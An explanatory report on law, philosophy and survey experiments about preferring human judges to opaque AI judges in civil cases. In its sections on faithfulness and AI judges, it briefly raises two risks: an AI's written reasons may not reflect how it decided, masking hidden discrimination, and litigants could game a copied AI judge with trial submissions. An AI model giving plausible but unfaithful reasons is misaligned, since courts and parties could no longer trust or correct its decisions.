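# Why a human judge may be preferred over an inscrutable AI decision-maker in civil litigation and bench trials

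## How a civil case is decided and what makes a decision-maker inscrutable

Civil litigation covers disputes over rights, duties or money, not criminal prosecutions. A human judge decides these cases, sometimes with a jury, and until recently nobody had to defend that arrangement because there was no alternative. AI systems can now read a case file and write something that looks like a judgment. One common argument for keeping human judges is that parties want to persuade whoever decides their case, and to know the reasons for the decision so that they can answer them. A machine whose workings nobody can follow seems to frustrate both wishes. Whether it does depends a good deal on what courts already do, and fail to do, for the parties.

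### From complaint to appeal

Suppose a bakery in Minnesota buys an oven for $40,000. The owner says the salesman told her it could run all week without being shut down for cleaning. The order form contains nothing about this. Six weeks later, the oven burns out. The seller blames the missed cleaning and refuses a refund, so the bakery sues.

U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the federal judiciary's outline for the public, describes the steps in a civil case, and a state court hearing a claim of this size would follow much the same steps. The bakery files a complaint, which sets out the harm, how the seller caused it and what the bakery wants the court to order. The seller files an answer. These pleadings establish what the two sides dispute, which here is what the salesman said and whether saying it bound the seller. Discovery follows, and each side must hand over documents and the names of witnesses.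 The bakery's lawyer may question the salesman under oath before trial while a court reporter records every word.

According to U.S. Courts, "the overwhelming majority" of civil cases end before trial. Some settle, which judges encourage, and others end when a judge rules on a motion. One such ruling is summary judgment, which a judge grants when no disputed fact needs a trial and the law favours the party asking for it.

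The bakery's case does need a trial, because two people remember the same conversation differently. Both testify, the lawyers object to each other's questions, and each side makes a closing argument. The bakery has to prove its version by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than not.

If the bakery wins, the decision contains a finding of fact (the salesman did say it) and a conclusion of law (a statement like that is a warranty, a binding promise about the goods, so the seller must pay). An appeals court considers the legal question afresh, but it leaves findings of fact alone unless they are clearly wrong, partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses. It is therefore hard for the seller to win an appeal by arguing that the judge believed the wrong person, and much easier by arguing that she misread the law of warranty, provided she wrote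 down what law she applied.

### Bench trials and the duty to give findings

In a bench trial, the judge decides the facts and applies the law without a jury. This is the default in federal civil cases. Under Rule 38, in *Title VI. Trials (Rules 38-53)*, a party who wants a jury must demand one in writing within 14 days of the last pleading on the issue or lose the right to one.

A federal civil jury has six to twelve members, who must normally reach a unanimous verdict. The jury usually announces who won and any damages, without giving reasons. The court may ask it written questions about particular facts, but doesn't have to. A judge sitting without a jury must explain her decision. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 52. Findings and Conclusions by the Court; Judgment on Partial Findings* requires the court to "find the facts specially and state its conclusions of law separately".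 "Specially" means issue by issue, rather than only stating the result. The bakery would also get findings and conclusions in its own state's courts, because Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 52. Findings by the Court* has nearly identical wording.

In 1946, the committee responsible for the federal rules explained that writing findings helps the judge reach a judgment, gives the appeals court something to review, and settles how far the ruling extends, so that the parties cannot fight over the same point again. The committee added that findings should be the judge's own determination and not the "long, often argumentative statements of successful counsel". Some judges were already signing text that somebody else had written, and the committee objected to this decades before AI could draft findings.

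The duty is limited. Findings can be brief, and the judge can give them aloud. Rule 52 also exempts rulings on most motions, including motions for summary judgment, where a separate rule provides only that the judge "should" state reasons. Because of these exemptions, and because many cases never reach trial and juries decide some of the rest, few American litigants ever receive full findings of fact from a human judge.

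Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights imposes a similar duty by giving litigants a right to a reasoned judgment. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) discuss this right alongside the right to adversarial proceedings, which obliges a court to disclose the relevant documents it holds. They found no ruling that clarifies what either right requires when a court uses AI.

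### The right to be heard

Lawyers call the right to be heard *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". According to Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*, American constitutional law requires this opportunity to come "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner", and civil parties are as entitled to an impartial decision-maker as criminal defendants are.

In *Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013), a UK Supreme Court case about prisoners, Lord Reed gave two justifications for the right to a hearing that apply to judicial and administrative decisions generally. The first is that hearings produce better decisions, because the decision-maker receives the relevant information and somebody tests it. The second is respect for the people whose rights are at stake, who ought to be able to take part in the decision if they have something relevant to say.

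To separate the two, Lord Reed used an old judicial remark that God did not pass sentence on Adam before calling on him to make his defence. An omniscient judge learns nothing from a hearing, so the hearing must have had another purpose. If this is right, even a perfectly accurate AI judge would have to hear the parties. But the example doesn't show that a judge must be human, since God is not human and nobody thinks that made Adam's hearing defective.

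*Osborn* also connects being heard with being given reasons. It quotes Lord Bingham, another senior British judge, on how hard it is to argue effectively "without knowing the points which are troubling the decision-maker". So reasons matter before the decision as well as after it. In the oven trial, the judge might interrupt the closing argument to ask why the manual recommends weekly cleaning if it was unnecessary. The bakery's lawyer could then address a doubt that would otherwise have lost the case. A psychiatrist who sat on the Parole Board recalled that evidence at oral hearings was sometimes enough to reverse a preliminary view, though one person's recollection is weak evidence of how often this happens.

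### Arbitration

Parties can contract out of most of this. If the order form had contained an arbitration clause, the dispute would have gone to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker the parties agree to use, whose binding decision is called an award.

American courts review arbitration awards only narrowly. The Federal Arbitration Act lists the grounds for setting one aside, and the National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Sends Mixed Message on Arbitration* gives the examples of an arbitrator who was biased or exceeded their powers. A mistake about the law of warranty is not on the list. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that parties cannot add grounds by contract under the Act's fast procedure for enforcing awards, though it left open other routes to court. The reason was speed and finality. According to the American Society of International Law,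 the majority worried that wider review would make arbitration the prelude to a long and expensive court case.

Even when the reasons for an arbitration award reveal a legal error, a party can seldom do anything about it, so the outcome depends almost entirely on persuading the arbitrator beforehand. In exchange, the parties get to choose who decides, unlike litigants in court.

### Three sources of inscrutability

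A decision-maker is inscrutable when the parties cannot find out the actual grounds for the result. This can have different causes, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

The simplest cause of inscrutability is secrecy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the term "proprietary opacity" for cases where a company withholds a model's internals, data or instructions as trade secrets. A court could in principle fix this by ordering disclosure.

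Disclosing a complex model does not make it understandable. If the bakery's lawyer were given every number inside a large neural network, she would learn nothing about why her client lost. Abiri worries that a decision without intelligible reasons looks arbitrary to the person it affects, even when it is correct. Published principles, short letters of explanation and a real second look at the decision could partly address this concern, and Abiri does not conclude that every output must be open to detailed inspection.

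An explanation may also fail to match what caused the decision. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for how closely the two match. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe LIME, a well-known technique for explaining an opaque system from outside. It alters the input slightly, records how the output changes, and builds a simple model of which features mattered. The explanation may hold for that one case and fail for the next, and several contradictory explanations can fit the same system equally well.

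This is arguably the worst of the three for a litigant, because she does not know that anything is missing. If the bakery loses because the seller's brief was longer, but the stated reason is that the owner's memory was vague, the owner will spend her appeal defending her memory.

How much that matters depends on why parties should be able to contest decisions, that is, to challenge the grounds beforehand or on review. An unfaithful explanation is of little use for correcting errors, as Metikoš and van Domselaar explain, but plausible reasons may be enough if the purpose is to treat the party as someone capable of reasoning. Nobody can see a human judge's real motives, and lawyers argue with the reasons on the page. Some philosophers therefore consider it a double standard to demand more of machines. The reply is that a plausible but false explanation can make a system look respectable when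 it is, for example, quietly discriminating.

The double-standard point has some force. *AI, Judges and Judgement*, a paper by Buckland, a former British justice secretary, cites research on American asylum cases in which one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Unless the two judges saw very different applicants, something about the judges themselves was deciding cases, and neither is likely to have written it down.

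### From risk scores to written opinions

Much of the older writing on algorithms in court concerns a different kind of machine. The standard example from the 2010s is COMPAS, a program that American judges have used in bail and sentencing to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It takes in facts about a person and produces a risk score, using a formula that the company selling it kept secret. Buckland counts it among the predictive algorithms that assist a judge rather than replace one. Programs of this kind cannot take arguments as input. But this sort of inscrutability may be avoidable. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss, has argued that models simple enough to read can predict reoffending just as well.

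A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers set the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities by training the model to predict huge amounts of existing text, and then to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. To decide the oven case, someone would feed in the pleadings, exhibits and transcript with an instruction to find the facts, apply Minnesota law and write an opinion. The same process would generate both the result and the reasons. If the opinion states the winner first, the model generates the reasons as a continuation of text that already contains the result. Many current models write out lengthy reasoning before they answer,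 but that order alone does not prove that the reasoning determined the result, and researchers have had to test that by experiment.

A language model can take argument into account, because a better brief is a different input, so the old complaint that a machine only produces a number and cannot respond to argument does not apply. Its output even has the form that Rule 52 asks for. But a language model can produce respectable reasons for either side on request, so the reasons it gives are weak evidence of how it reached the result. There is also no obvious simpler substitute. Metikoš and van Domselaar observe that requiring directly interpretable models could exclude language models from legal proceedings altogether.

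### AI judges and AI-assisted decisions

In this report, an AI judge is an AI system that itself decides who wins, whether in a court, an arbitration or an experiment. An AI-assisted decision is one that a human signs after an AI system has summarised or analysed the case or drafted the decision. This distinction holds only if the human does some of the deciding. If a judge signs a draft without checking it, the AI has in effect decided the case, and the losing party may be unable to tell.

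By December 2026 courts had made fair progress in using AI for assistance but had hardly moved towards AI judges. *Not a Robot Judge* (Giacalone, 2026) describes civil justice in the same way. A Dutch court had piloted a language model to help write criminal verdicts, and India was piloting research and dictation tools for judges, according to IANS's *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reported that judges in California were testing an AI assistant and that parties would not know whether it was reviewing their case.

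The case for preferring a human judge then rests on two claims. The first is that parties want a decision-maker they can persuade, and a human judge can be persuaded in a way that an AI judge cannot. The second is that parties need reasons they can contest, and an inscrutable AI judge cannot supply them. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a jury can be persuaded but gives no reasons, and a party can check every step of a published scoring formula but cannot change the result by argument.

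## Karnow's choice between a judge and a more accurate algorithm

Curtis Karnow, a now-retired California judge, made the claim about persuasion in a legal newspaper in March 2020, before AI systems could read a brief. The algorithms used in court at the time were usually risk-scoring tools.

In *Algorithms and the persuadable judge*, Karnow (2020) asks the reader to imagine a court dispute and a choice of two doors. Behind one is a judge or a jury. Nobody knows the judge's record in such disputes, and the jury has none, because its twelve members have never sat together before. Behind the other is an algorithm that reaches the right result 95% of the time, but nobody knows how it works, because it trained itself.

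Karnow admits that the set-up is a little odd. Civil cases often have no single right result, since a range of damages may be reasonable, so the 95% figure makes most sense for the question of who wins. He also assumes the training data is unbiased. This lets him isolate the intuition that people prefer a human decision-maker even when they have no reason to think the human is more likely to be right.

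Karnow's explanation does not depend on humans being easier to understand than algorithms. "No one knows how the human mind decides," he writes, and lawyers commonly describe a jury trial as rolling the dice. Defenders of algorithms also argue that human decisions are opaque. In *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, Pasquale and Cashwell quote a Wisconsin state lawyer who defended opaque sentencing software by arguing that nobody knows what goes on inside a judge's mind either.

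For Karnow, the difference is that with a judge "we think we can affect the result". Every party believes its case is peculiar in some way that matters, and wants to say so. With an algorithm, the party can't be sure that the peculiarity will count. The party doesn't know what data the algorithm was trained on, and even if the algorithm does evaluate the peculiarity, it is still a probability function that may get this case wrong. Karnow places the "felt power to affect the court's decision" near the heart of due process.

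He adds that the law often gives a judge a list of factors to consider, which makes the human black box "permeable". An appeals court can also review a judge's use of discretion, and its ruling then constrains later judges. He was unsure what reviewing an algorithm's decision would involve. The column concludes that algorithms might persuade, but only humans can be persuaded.

According to this argument, a party can reasonably choose an inscrutable judge. If that is right, the problem with the algorithm is not its inscrutability, and making its reasoning understandable would not be enough to fix it.

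### What the odds favour

Karnow gives the judge no accuracy figure, though he mentions 50-50 and 70-30 as odds someone might guess for a jury. Suppose the judge is right 70% of the time, and that the judge and the algorithm each err as often against buyers as against sellers. If the bakery deserves to win its oven case, it wins 95% of the time before the algorithm and 70% before the judge. If it deserves to lose, it wins 5% of the time before the algorithm and 30% before the judge.

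The owner doesn't know for certain which of these describes her. Let *p* be the probability she puts on having a good case. Her chance of winning is then:

- before the algorithm, 0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.05 + 0.90*p*
- before the judge, 0.70*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*) = 0.30 + 0.40*p*

The two are equal when 0.50*p* = 0.25, so the break-even belief is 50%.

| Owner's belief that her case is good | Chance of winning before the algorithm | Chance of winning before the judge |
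| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 23% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 77% | 62% |
| 100% | 95% | 70% |

The break-even point doesn't depend on the figures chosen. Suppose the algorithm is right with probability *a*, the judge is right with probability *j*, and the owner is in the right with probability *p* by her own estimate. The algorithm's advantage to her is then (*a* − *j*)(2*p* − 1), which is positive whenever the algorithm is more accurate than the judge and *p* is above one half.

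Both parties in a trial often think they are right. Given these numbers, both should choose the algorithm, and only people who suspect they deserve to lose should want the judge. A confident party who still prefers the judge either wants something besides the best chance of winning or doubts that the 95% applies to her.

The doubt can be reasonable, because an algorithm with high overall accuracy may still have very different error rates for the two sides. Suppose nine out of ten sellers in oven disputes deserve to win. A program that always got those cases right and flipped a coin in the others would be right 95% of the time. A buyer who deserved to win would do so half the time before that program and 70% of the time before the judge. Before choosing, the bakery's lawyer should ask how often the algorithm is right when the buyer deserves to win.

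### A fact the algorithm cannot register

The next example returns to equal error rates and adds a fact. Three weeks after delivery, the seller's technician told the bakery's owner to leave the cleaning until his next visit. The algorithm's only inputs are the order form, the maintenance log and the date of the breakdown, so the technician's instruction is left out. Without it the bakery looks careless, so the algorithm treats a good case as an ordinary bad one and finds for the bakery 5% of the time. The judge hears the testimony and gets the case right 70% of the time, her usual rate.

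Suppose the owner is certain that she deserves to win, but unsure whether her case depends on something the algorithm cannot detect. If *q* is the probability that it does, her chance of winning before the algorithm is 0.95(1 − *q*) + 0.05*q*, or 0.95 − 0.90*q*. This drops below the judge's 0.70 once *q* passes about 28%. Above that, she should choose the judge, even though the algorithm is far more accurate on average.

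But such cases can't be common. If the algorithm gets 95% of them wrong and is still right 95% of the time overall, they make up at most about one case in nineteen, even if it gets all the others right. So if every party thinks its own case is peculiar in this way, nearly all of them are wrong. The owner has better evidence than most, since she remembers the conversation, but she doesn't have a list of the algorithm's inputs. Giving her one would tell her whether to choose the judge or the algorithm without explaining how the algorithm works.

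Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, discusses a real example of this problem. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, who lost federal housing assistance until a conscientious person looked into it. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, still does not think everybody should have a right to a human decision. The people who ask for a human will include some whom the machine correctly refused, and the human has no easy way to tell them from those it wrongly refused. Wealth and social class may predict who asks for a human better than merit does. He also cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk-assessment tool made its predictions less accurate. He would rather improve the data for everyone, which in the oven case would mean adding an input for testimony.

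This is a good answer for a housing agency but a less convincing one for a trial, where the facts that might matter are too varied to list beforehand. Huq more or less accepts this. His argument covers decisions that officials make in large numbers, with enough past data to predict from, which he says excludes many matters that courts now resolve by trial. He would also keep machines from making morally charged judgments. Within those limits he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", one that respects due process, privacy and equality. So although he rejects a general right to a human decision, he isn't proposing AI judges for bench trials, and his article is weaker evidence against Karnow than its conclusion suggests.

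Governments have mostly endorsed the human review that Karnow rejects, at least formally. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States among those that support human review of important algorithmic decisions.

### Participation by proofs and arguments

So far the hearing has mattered only because it gets information to the decision-maker. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argues that the hearing is what makes a proceeding adjudication. The parties get to present proofs and reasoned arguments to someone whose job is to attend to them. A judge at a livestock fair has the title and is supposed to be impartial, but the job doesn't require hearing from the animals' owners. A court judge who sleeps through counsel's argument does something seriously wrong, unlike a voter who falls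 asleep during a political broadcast.

He concludes from this that court decisions should be rational. Two people who trade potatoes for onions need not defend the bargain on general grounds. But a party in court can take part only by arguing, so if the decision makes no pretence to rationality, the proceeding "becomes a farce". As Huq points out, he did not think the decision-maker must always state reasons.

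Fuller's account helps to identify which kind of influence over the result is worth protecting, since a bribe is influence too. A party can fairly ask that good evidence and good arguments make a difference. If the algorithm behind the door cannot take in an argument, it fails this test however accurate it is, just as an extremely good livestock judge would. But the test doesn't obviously require a human. An AI judge that took in both sides' arguments, and whose decisions depended on how good they were, would seem to pass.

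The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a related complaint about theories that define courts by their results. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, he lists ten procedural rights that people should have before government imposes a serious loss on them. They include a right to argue about what the law means for the case, a right to reasons that respond to the arguments, and some right of appeal. He objects that the twentieth-century legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defined courts by their power to rule authoritatively on whether somebody broke a rule. A secret tribunal that heard nobody would fit that definition, and so would Karnow's algorithm.

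On this view, accuracy is only one purpose of a hearing. Law & Liberty's *Thinking About the Rule of Law*, a review of Waldron's collected essays, finds in them a commitment to "the dignity of human agency". The bakery owner has a view about what happened and what the law required of her, and a hearing treats her as someone whose view must be answered. An engineer deciding whether to scrap the oven has no such duty, because the oven has no view to answer. Lord Reed made a similar point about respect in *Osborn*. Both arguments show why a party should get a hearing, but not that a human must conduct it.

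Huq doubts that dignity favours humans at all. An official in a welfare office or criminal court may sum a person up in a few minutes, dislike them, and air their faults in front of strangers, and some people would find a machine less humiliating. This argument is weaker for a two-day trial about an oven, but many small civil claims are probably handled more like welfare cases than like that trial.

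### Whether the power to influence is real

Karnow emphasizes a party's sense that it can change the result. Taken literally, this is a low standard, because a judge could decide the case from the papers, listen politely for two days, and still give the party that sense. The bakery owner would be furious if she found out the judge had done this, which suggests that she wanted real influence.

If the bakery can influence the judge, so can the seller, who may well have the better lawyer. A judge who is right 70% of the time gives a party with a bad case a 30% chance of winning. Some of that chance comes from the judge's own error, and some presumably comes from skilful argument for the wrong side. Being able to sway the judge therefore helps people with good cases only to the extent that good arguments move her more than bad ones do.

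One could test this by keeping the case the same and changing the quality of the arguments. That is hard to do in real courts, where a judge normally tries a case once, but Suttle and Lillis have done it with AI judges. If the influence turned out to be mostly imaginary, the remaining preference for a human judge might be a simple liking for human company. Huq suggests that the demand for human review could be little more than "an aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a response to his article, also says that the preference for humans may fade in time.

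### Volokh's test

Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, made the most direct challenge to the preference for a human judge a year before Karnow's two doors. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argues that people should assess an AI judge by its output and ignore how it got there. He proposes a contest in which a program and perhaps ten ordinary judges write opinions in the same cases. A panel, perhaps of retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which. If the program persuades the panel at least as often as the average judge does, Volokh thinks courts should in principle accept it, provided they can protect it from hacking. It doesn't have to match the best judges, because most litigants don't get them.

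Karnow chose persuasion as the test for opinions because lawyers disagree about the correct answer, and a panel member who finds an opinion convincing has by definition accepted its result. He would test fact-finding differently, because the truth about what happened doesn't depend on whether anyone is convinced. He would use recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know who was lying, and count how often the program gets it right.

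The program would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, estimate which would convince the panel most, and issue that one. The opinion need not describe what went on inside the program. Volokh thinks the program is similar in this way to a human judge, who often can't say why she believed one witness over another.

The test doesn't show the bakery's lawyer whether she can persuade the program, because it measures only whether the program's opinion persuades the panel. In principle, a program could pass without ever reading a brief. Volokh recognizes this and says that briefs might become unnecessary, because a program able to write the best opinion for each side could find the arguments by itself. He would still allow briefs in case litigants have a right to present their arguments or another program notices something that the AI judge missed.

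Still, his design is open to persuasion in a fairly strict sense. The bakery wins if the best opinion in its favour scores higher than the best opinion against it. A brief with an argument the program had missed would improve the favourable opinion and could change the result. An argument the program had already found would change nothing, but omitting it would not make the bakery lose. Waldron would presumably say that the court should hear the argument anyway.

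The opposite danger is that the program may be too easy to influence. Volokh worries that legally irrelevant wording might swing a decision. If litigants could run copies of the program, a well-funded one could try thousands of versions of its submissions and file the version that won. Lawyers already rehearse before mock juries, but not before a copy of the actual judge. Since one program might decide a large share of all cases, a trick that worked once would keep working. Litigants who used such tricks would be able to affect the result, but not through reasoned argument.

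### Which premises changed

In *Machine intelligence in court* (December 2022), Karnow expected humans to keep doing nearly all judicial work for the foreseeable future. He doubted a program could get enough examples to learn from, because cases vary so much, even within one area of law. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a month earlier. Language models learn from text of every kind, so they can produce a ruling on a motion without training on thousands of earlier rulings on similar motions.

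In *Keep humans on the bench*, the retired Los Angeles judge John Kralik (2026) describes a program that takes in case documents, sets out the issues and arguments, and drafts a tentative ruling for a judge to edit. He accepts that computers can do judges' work, in some cases better than judges can, and by August 2026 he no longer based his argument for human judges on what computers can't do.

The premise that an algorithm cannot respond to a party's argument was true of risk-scoring software, but it no longer holds for language models. A litigant mostly cares whether a better argument improves her chance of winning, which can now be measured, even if it is debatable whether a language model is ever really "persuaded". The point about legal factors is also weaker, since a court could instruct a language model to make a finding on each factor. An appeals court could check an AI judge's written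 opinion for legal errors much as it checks a human's, though the opinion might not match how the model reached the result.

Language models are still opaque, and explanations of machine learning can still mislead, as Karnow warned in the later column. The 95% figure remains an assumption, and it is hard to say what would establish it where a civil case has no single right answer.

Some defences of human judges rest on empathy and accountability rather than persuasion. Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, argued in June 2026 that a judge needs to empathise with people and that moral and emotional responses are part of the job (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that arguments from the flaws of human judges leave out the emotional and moral side of deciding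 about people. Volokh answers that litigants need compassionate judgments, and that a panel could rate opinions for compassion too. Kralik adds that judges must personally defend their decisions and can face disciplinary charges, which is harder for an AI to imitate than compassion.

Lord Sumption also considers the losing side, which the choice between the two doors leaves out. He says people will not accept adverse decisions from what seems to be a machine as readily as they accept them from a human. This matters because courts rely on most losers to comply without being forced. Volokh concedes that the public's refusal to accept AI judges, even if irrational, may be reason enough not to have them. But he expects opinion to shift with familiarity, as it did for in vitro fertilisation, which 26% of Americans approved of in a 1969 poll and 60% in a different poll in 1978. Surveys that ask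 people to rate the fairness of human and AI judges test part of Lord Sumption's prediction.

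## Experiments on whether people find AI judges fair

Lord Sumption's prediction concerns people who lose, as do the two experiments on American adults in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022). Each participant read a short story in which either a human or an algorithm decides a case against a man named John Smith, then rated how fair the procedure was. The human-AI fairness gap is the average rating for the human minus the average rating for the algorithm.

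A large gap would support Lord Sumption's worry about compliance, since earlier research in legal psychology found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair.

### Three cases that John Smith loses

In the civil version of the story, John buys a $2,500 camera online and finds what he thinks is a smudge on the lens. The retailer refuses a refund, and the terms of sale require arbitration of all disputes. Both sides agree that he should get his money back if a permanent smudge is discolouring his photos, so the arbitrator only has to decide whether there is a smudge and whether the photos are discoloured. In another version, John wants bail after the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the remaining one, he wants a lighter sentence after a bank teller has a fatal heart attack during his robbery. John loses in all three versions, getting no refund,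 no bail and the maximum sentence.

The researchers preregistered both experiments, meaning they recorded their plans in advance. They randomly varied three details besides the type of case. The first was whether a human or an algorithm made the decision. Participants read that the decision-maker was highly competent either way. The second was whether John had a hearing. At a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. The third was whether the decision was interpretable, meaning it followed a flowchart anyone could rerun with different facts, or too complex to describe in simple terms.

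The first study had 1,710 participants in September 2020, recruited to match the US population in age, gender, race and politics. They rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7, and the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower on average. The paper's regression gives these averages for each case, with rounding:

| Case | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera refund (arbitration) | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
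| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentencing | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The gap is smallest in the camera story, but only about a third of the participants read it, and the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.7. The researchers found no evidence that the gap varies between cases, though their study was too small to rule out a fairly large difference.

The gap is also modest compared with how much individual ratings varied. The paper's standard errors imply that these ratings had a standard deviation of about two points, so the overall gap is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The kind of case mattered more than whether the decision-maker was human. Participants rated an algorithm that gave John the maximum sentence as fairer than a human arbitrator who refused him a refund. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. Participants may also have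 felt that the customer was more in the right than the robber. Either way, an AI arbitrator would not need a high fairness rating to match the human one.

None of the participants had lost anything. The bakery owner in the oven case would have $40,000 at stake and would have spent months preparing. She might care much more than someone reading a page about a camera, or care about different things.

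### Algorithmic offsetting

Hearings and flowcharts each raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points in the first study. In the camera case, a hearing raised ratings by an average of 0.46 points across human and algorithmic arbitrators, which is more than the gap between the two.

The second study, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants, enough to examine whether a hearing or a flowchart helps an algorithm as much as a human. Participants rated human judges 0.58 points fairer than algorithms. A hearing added 0.29 points and a flowchart 0.30, so the two together would roughly close the gap if their effects add up. Participants did rate an algorithm with both about as fair as a human with neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting".

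However, this comparison gives the AI judge better procedures than the human judge. A human judge who also holds a hearing and follows a flowchart gets higher ratings too, and the fairness gap between human and AI judges returns. Offsetting the gap with better procedures is therefore most relevant where people currently get a human decision on the papers with little explanation, and where an AI judge could give them more. A bench trial already includes a full hearing and written findings, so an AI judge would have less to add.

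Participants did not consider a hearing before a machine meaningless, although the researchers had thought they might. This fits older psychological research showing that people apply social rules to computers. For example, people rate a computer more favorably when that same computer asks for the rating.

But a hearing before a human may still be worth more than one before an algorithm. In the first study, a hearing added 0.47 points for a human and 0.13 for an algorithm. In the second, the figures were 0.36 and 0.23. Neither difference is statistically significant alone, but their precision-weighted average is about 0.17 points, which is borderline significant. This calculation is rough because the first study mixes three kinds of case, but I would not conclude from these results that the two hearings are equally valuable.

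Both studies also predate ChatGPT, so participants had to imagine a machine that could follow what John said. People who have since used a language model know that it can respond to an argument but can also make things up, and it's hard to guess which would affect their ratings more. In the story, John also speaks but never finds out what the algorithm understood, unlike parties who can check an AI system's summary of their case before it decides.

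The flowchart resembles current AI even less. Chen and colleagues used "interpretable" to mean that John could work out how much each factor mattered, which they distinguished from merely giving him a reason. A language model can write an opinion that gives many reasons without providing anything like the flowchart, so these results don't establish that a well-written AI opinion would narrow the gap.

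### Accuracy, thoroughness and voice

Participants also estimated how often the decision-maker was correct. They rated whether it had considered all the relevant facts and understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments. A mediation analysis of these answers estimated how much of the effect passed through each belief. If beliefs about accuracy explained the whole gap, two people with the same accuracy estimate would give the same fairness rating, even if one was rating a human's decision and the other an algorithm's.

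In the bail study, perceived accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, thoroughness for 27%, understanding John's perspective for 12%, and voice for only 2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that people mainly expect an algorithm to do the job less well, and that the gap could shrink or even reverse if algorithms prove more accurate.

This fits poorly with Karnow's explanation that people prefer a judge because they think they can affect the result. If that were the main reason, one might expect voice to account for much more than 2%.

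However, the voice question was about whether John felt able to speak, and nobody asked participants whether anything he said could have changed the decision. Thoroughness may be closer to what Karnow had in mind. If the bakery owner fears that an algorithm will ignore the technician's instruction about cleaning, she is worried that it won't consider all the relevant facts.

The percentages also depend on the strong assumption that nothing else influences both the beliefs and the fairness ratings, which the researchers acknowledge they cannot verify. They adjusted for trust in legal authorities, but someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge might rate it lower on every question. The analysis would then count the effect of that dislike as an effect of perceived accuracy.

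Participants had read, in the same words, that the algorithm and the human judge each predicted "to a very high degree of accuracy", but they still thought the algorithm was less accurate. Some people may therefore choose the judge when offered Karnow's two doors because they don't believe the 95% figure.

### Whether people value a voice that changes nothing

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why people want to be heard. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker emphasised control, arguing that people want to speak because it may improve their result. Later researchers argued that people also value speaking for its own sake, because being allowed to speak shows that they count as members of the community.

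Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated the wish to influence a decision from the wish to be heard in a 1990 experiment in which students worked towards a goal set by the experimenter. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter fixed the goal, some gave it afterwards, when it could no longer change the goal, and some never gave it. Students who spoke afterwards thought the procedure was fairer than those who never spoke, and students who spoke beforehand thought it fairer still, so both motives seem to be real.

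A litigant might therefore benefit from a hearing even if she cannot persuade the judge. But people need to feel that their participation is not a sham. Chen and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Derek Avery and Miguel Quiñones, which found that speaking up made a procedure seem less fair when people had little influence over the result. Chen and colleagues also worry that designers could exploit the value of being heard by adding long hearings that never change an outcome.

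Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested the two motives with AI systems that screen job applications. They had 1,919 American job seekers each choose eight times between two hiring systems. The systems differed at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, an appeal to a human or an independent bias audit. This design, called a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature changes the chance that someone picks a system.

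Suppose appeals reverse half of all wrongful rejections. Out of 100 qualified applicants, appeals would correct five rejections if the system wrongly rejects 10%, and fifteen if it wrongly rejects 30%. Applicants who want an appeal only to correct errors should value it more when the error rate is higher.

The option to appeal raised applicants' chance of choosing a screening system by about 16 percentage points, and this effect barely changed with the system's error rate. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat a change of up to five points as negligible, and this one was negligible even under a three-point limit. This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the control theory. It doesn't prove that applicants value appeals as a sign of respect, because nobody told them how well the appeals worked, and they may have assumed that a company with a bad screening system would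 run bad appeals too.

Having a human in the decision had an effect of 27 points, about the same as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. Respondents were told each system's error rate, so this is some evidence that they preferred humans for reasons beyond accuracy, although they may have doubted the stated rate or expected the human to improve on it.

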